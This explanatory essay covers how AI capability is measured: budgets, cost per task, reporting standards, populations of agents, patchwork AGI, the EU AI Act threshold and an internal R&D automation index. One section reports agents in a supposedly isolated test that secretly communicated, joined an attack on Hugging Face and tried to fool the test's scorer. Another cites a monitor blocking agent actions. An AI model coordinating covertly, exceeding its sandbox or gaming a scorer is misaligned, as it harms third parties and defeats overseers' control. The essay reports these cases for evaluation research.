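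Fixed budgets also make dishonest or careless comparisons harder. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that companies announce the open problems their models solve but often don't disclose the failures, the number of attempts or the cost. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". If a company can keep spending until something works and then report only the success, nobody else can calculate a success rate. A limit that applies to every model and problem prevents this.

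Finally, a modest budget may be the relevant one, because most people use AI systems at ordinary settings and wouldn't pay $300 for an answer. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report results over a range of budgets. They consider the low end informative because it shows what people with few resources could do, including people who want to cause harm.

These are good reasons to choose one budget for a particular purpose and keep to it, but they don't justify treating the result as the limit of what a model can do. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points, so the score at the usual budget is a fair estimate of what longer attempts can achieve in that harness. On FrontierMath, a larger budget added over ten points. A tester can't know which case applies without trying a larger budget at least once.

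### Price per completed task

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) argue in *Beyond Success Rate* that a security team needs to know how much capability it gets for its money, not only how much a model can do with a generous budget. They gave models 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, repeated the set three times, and recorded the cost.

| Model | Limit per challenge | Solved | Attempts refused | Reported cost per solved challenge |
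|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 6% | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0% | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0% | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 4% | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 91% | $0.42 |

The costs in the last column are probably about three times too high, because each seems to be the total for all three rounds divided by the number of challenges solved in one round. This doesn't affect the comparison between models.

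Opus 4.8 and the cheaper DeepSeek run solved almost the same share of the challenges, but Opus cost three times as much per solution, which the success rate alone doesn't show. Price alone would be even more misleading, because it makes GPT-5.6 Sol look like the best bargain in the table. That model refused 106 of its 117 attempts on safety grounds, which cost almost nothing, and solved the other 11 cheaply.

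Solving one more challenge can also cost much more than the average. When DeepSeek's spending limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10, it solved four more challenges for another $18.45. By the same accounting, that is about $4.60 each, more than four times the average at the lower limit. On a second benchmark, in which models investigated records of past attacks, doubling DeepSeek's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

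Kassianik and colleagues leave out the time that staff spend reviewing the work, which may be the largest expense. If each attempt has to be checked, the average cost is

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $5 and succeeds 90% of the time. If checking is free, a completed task costs $2 with the cheap model and about $5.60 with the expensive one. If an expert charges $20 to check each attempt, the costs rise to $42 and about $28, and the expensive model becomes the better choice. The price of a completed task therefore depends on what checking costs in a particular workplace as well as on the model.

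### What a score report has to state

A reader can interpret a single score if the report states the conditions under which it was obtained. Epoch's official run with Astra is a nearly complete example.

| What to state | Astra on FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|
| Exact model and settings | Pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra |
| Harness: tools, memory, access to information | Published code, a command line, Lean, persistent memory, 476,000 mathematics papers, no internet |
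| Budget per attempt, and whether the model could see it | $300 and 72 hours; the model could see what remained, but at the wrong prices |
| Number of attempts and method of choosing an answer | One attempt per problem |
| Scoring rule, including cheating and refusals | Only a proof or disproof that passes an automatic checker designed to resist cheating |
| Result, and how many failures hit the limit | 2 of 68 solved; the other 66 attempts reached the limit |

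The last row matters because a model that fails at the budget limit might have succeeded with a larger budget. If most failures happen at the limit, the score is best read as a minimum. If most models stop early, as they did on HealthBench by repeating the same answer, extending the same attempt is unlikely to help. The budget row should cover the resources on *PACE*'s list, since a limit in dollars means little to someone who pays different prices.

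Few published results come close to this standard. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including company reports and public leaderboards, that gave scores on their five main benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 57 gave no cost limit, and 34 didn't state how many attempts the model had at each task.

Reporting results at several budgets needn't cost much more than reporting them at one. If the harness records how much a model had spent when it solved each task, the tester can later count how many tasks it would have solved with any smaller limit. Kassianik and colleagues got DeepSeek's result at $0.80 by replaying the $2.10 run this way. The method works best when the model can't see its budget, as in their experiment, because then the limit can't affect how it works on a task.

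## What does testing one model miss about the strength of many?

Even a complete report on Astra's attempts at Erdős's problems describes one system working on one problem at a time, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model together. What the copies achieve also depends on their number, speed, memory and tools, and on how well they coordinate.

Two firms can run the same model, with the same benchmark score, and get very different results. Suppose each copy of the model has a one in 1,000 chance each day of finding a way to speed up a slow database. A firm with 100 separate copies will wait about ten days for the first discovery, and then only the copy that made it can use it. A firm with 10,000 copies and a shared notebook can expect about ten discoveries on the first day, and every copy can use them the next morning.

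More copies can also make things worse. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In a large population, rare behaviour also happens regularly. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitoring system checked their actions and blocked about one in 47,000. A test of 1,000 actions would have had a 2% chance of including a blocked action. But the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the system must have blocked over 21,000 actions.

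### How many copies could run?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could supply. Epoch first calculated how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day, and did so in two ways:

- **From the chips.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, for running models. Together they could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
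- **From usage.** ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens.

Epoch combined these into a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. Deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work is harder.

| Method of comparison | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers |
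|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch's overall estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A third method, which divides the chips' computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. The results differ so much because nobody knows how much human work a token represents, and the amount varies from task to task.

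Digital workers and running copies are different units. If each copy produces 100 tokens per second, 19 trillion tokens a day is the output of about 2.2 million copies running around the clock, each doing about three human workdays every 24 hours. Most of this capacity was already in use. The estimate based on usage counts the tokens that ChatGPT's users were receiving, so OpenAI could not have put millions of digital workers on a new project without taking them away from its customers.

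Epoch also counts only tasks that the AI can do. Seven million digital workers could not replace seven million employees if each job included something GPT-5 couldn't do. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed instead supposes that language models could do every office job, but still estimates that current chips could replace only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers. Both estimates rely on METR's software tasks, so both could be wrong in the same direction if those tasks are unusual.

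Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing is rising threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If the number of digital workers rose in proportion, OpenAI's 7 million would have become about 21 million within a year. But newer models may need more computing per token or more tokens per task, and part of the spending goes to training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) should make such estimates less speculative, because it tracks how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and running models.

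If a developer publishes a model's weights, its own chips no longer limit how many copies can run. Anyone with access to other chips can run the model, and the developer can't know how many copies there are. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power is probably outside the leading developers.

### Could a network be general when no member is?

Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that it could appear first across a network of agents, none of which is generally capable. They call this *patchwork AGI*, and they define AGI as AI that can do any task people routinely do.

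Their argument begins with how uneven models are. The same model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then fail an easy one. Developers also give agents different tools and harnesses, so one agent becomes good at reading company filings and another at analysing data. Customers will keep paying for specialists, because the strongest model costs too much for jobs that a cheaper one does well enough. Shared communication standards let agents find one another and pass on work. If the network has a suitable agent for every kind of task, and tasks reach the right agents, the network can do everything people can.

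Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a lead agent that has to write a financial report. It asks one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract the figures, and a third to analyse trends by running code, then combines the results. They say the group can do financial analysis, which no member can do alone.

This is close to Drexler's argument for AI services, which they cite, but they worry most about a network that nobody designed as a whole. Its abilities might grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks. People might not recognise at first what had happened.

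The financial example is less convincing than it looks, because the helpers differ mainly in their tools. The lead agent might manage alone if it had a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents with the same tools as the teams completed about a third of the financial tasks, so they had some of the ability on their own.

A single model may also become general before any network does. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR has since measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Stronger models would improve a network too, so this objection is more about which comes first than about whether a patchwork is possible.

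Tomašev and colleagues expect AI groups to have advantages over human groups, partly because their members may be copies of one model, which are less likely to have conflicting aims. But a patchwork needs members with different skills, which copies don't provide. When Anthropic had 30 agents based on the same model start building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies.

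Agents can also fail to combine what they know, as they did when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the decisive evidence among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a similar test with two options. Groups of Mythos 5, its strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These results are evidence against a capable patchwork of weak agents, but much weaker evidence against one made of strong agents.

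Another of Anthropic's experiments was more favourable to groups. It gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. But the separate agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The group's larger total therefore came mainly from using more tokens and searching more widely, though choosing where to search may itself be a benefit of working as a group.

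It would also be hard to tell when a patchwork AGI had arrived. Tomašev and colleagues admit that including people in the network arguably makes the idea trivial, since people can already do whatever people can do. They would still count a network that set its own objectives and gave people only narrow tasks. They propose looking for a network that routinely solves a broad enough range of tasks that no member can solve alone. A fair test would have to give each member the same tools and budget as the whole group.

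In experiments so far, groups have done particular tasks better than individuals, which is far from general intelligence. But models that testers judge safe individually can have additional capabilities when combined.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test, intending each to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website.

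The agents divided their work. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that the others could learn from. A lone agent gains nothing from an experiment that ends its own run. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

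Tests of single instances can't show this, because the effect depended on the number of agents and the contact between them. Contact also makes results harder to interpret. A tester gets 1,000 independent results from 1,000 agents only if they work separately, because when agents share discoveries, one agent's success may depend on work by hundreds of others.

A single-instance test could still have revealed part of the problem. Of the 533 agents already active on the main message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A tester could show one agent similar messages from invented colleagues and record how often it agreed to help.

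It's unclear from the incident how much the agents gained by communicating. METR says it can't tell how hard the milestones were without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. During the period METR studied, they never achieved their main aim, a general way to fool the program that scored the test. The number of agents could also explain some of their success, since a few agents among tens of thousands will make unlikely discoveries even without help. Researchers would have to run the same number of agents with the same budget and no contact to separate the two effects.

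METR's investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The incident shows that a population can do something its testers didn't plan for, but we can't use it to estimate how often this will happen.

### What the EU's AI Act counts

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

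Epoch estimates that OpenAI's chips could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day in October 2025 to run its models. The 10²⁵ threshold covers the computing used to produce a model's weights but not the computing later used to run it. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ calculations is therefore below the threshold whether its owner runs one copy or a million. Ten different models that each took that many calculations to train are also below it, even if they work together, although their combined training took nine times the threshold.

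The threshold still has practical advantages. A developer can calculate the figure before releasing the model, and Epoch AI regards the computing used in training as a useful proxy for capability. But Epoch also warns that many models will exceed any threshold that regulators don't raise over time. The European Commission has the power to raise the threshold, which would reduce the number of models to examine. The models that dropped out, though, would generally be the smaller ones, which are also the cheapest to run in large numbers.

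The Commission can also designate a model individually, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* include the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Service Desk says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Developers of models with systemic risk must also consider how people will use those models in agents.

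These criteria cover much of what makes a population strong, but each decision based on them applies to one model. The Act also has rules for AI *systems*, which are models with added parts such as a user interface, and these rules cover agents too. But if agents from 20 companies hire one another for a job, each company might test its own product and comply with the law without anyone testing the network. The Service Desk describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

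### Measuring what the population achieves

Another approach is to measure the results of using AI. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. In September 2026, it published a prototype *R&D Automation Index*, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does.

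The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at level 5.

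To calculate this, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed types, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how the company did each type, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

The index covers what a benchmark leaves out, such as the number of agents, the company's own tools and data, and the people who work alongside the agents. But it measures only who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the tasks must be done in sequence, Claude finishes its 26% instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, then by Amdahl's law research becomes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude instead takes as long as the staff did, the index is the same but research is no faster.

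The index could also rise because the company gives Claude many small jobs that nobody would have done before. Claude rates its own maker's progress, and outsiders can't inspect the internal records. Other companies could use the same method, but their percentages might be hard to compare if they divide work into tasks differently.

Anthropic also has a test for a sustained doubling in the pace of research progress. In the simple example above, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. But a doubling might have other causes. Anthropic's fourfold annual growth in computing spending could speed up research even if people still did all of it.

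Progress also needs a unit. If a company's best model used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gains 20, progress has doubled on that index. On an index with differently spaced units, the same models might show a smaller or larger change. If the company waits a year to confirm that the doubling lasts, it will have made two years of progress at the old rate by then.

The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for particular automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed one, policymakers would encourage them to move resources to other work, such as developing new applications. These thresholds could give an earlier warning, because a regulator might notice a risky activity before it had any measurable effect on progress. Someone would still have to decide in advance which activities matter.

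### Models, systems and outcomes compared

The three kinds of measurement have different strengths.

| What people measure | Main strengths | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Testers can do it before release, repeat it and compare developers | Leaves out the number of copies, their contact with one another and many of their tools |
| A system | Includes the harness, tools and any team structure that the developer supplies | Leaves out connections that customers add later, and goes out of date when a part changes |
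| An outcome | Includes every copy in use, along with its tools and human colleagues | Comes after deployment, relies on company records and rarely identifies the cause |

A system test can include many agents, as Anthropic's search for security flaws did. That search cost far less than waiting to see what a large population would do in public. But 45 agents may behave differently from 30,000, just as one agent behaves differently from 45. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by trying several group sizes and checking whether the results change steadily, though they can't be sure a trend will continue beyond the largest group they tried.

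Of the three measures, only an outcome measure covers the whole population, but it can't replace a model test because its result may come too late to prevent harm. It is most informative when compared with tests of the model and of the whole system. Suppose the share of research that AI leads doubles in six months while the company keeps using the same model. Testing the model again would show no change, so the cause must be something else, such as more copies, better tools, better coordination, or managers who are more willing to delegate. A test of the whole system could rule out some of these, but only the company's records would show whether the managers' attitudes had changed.
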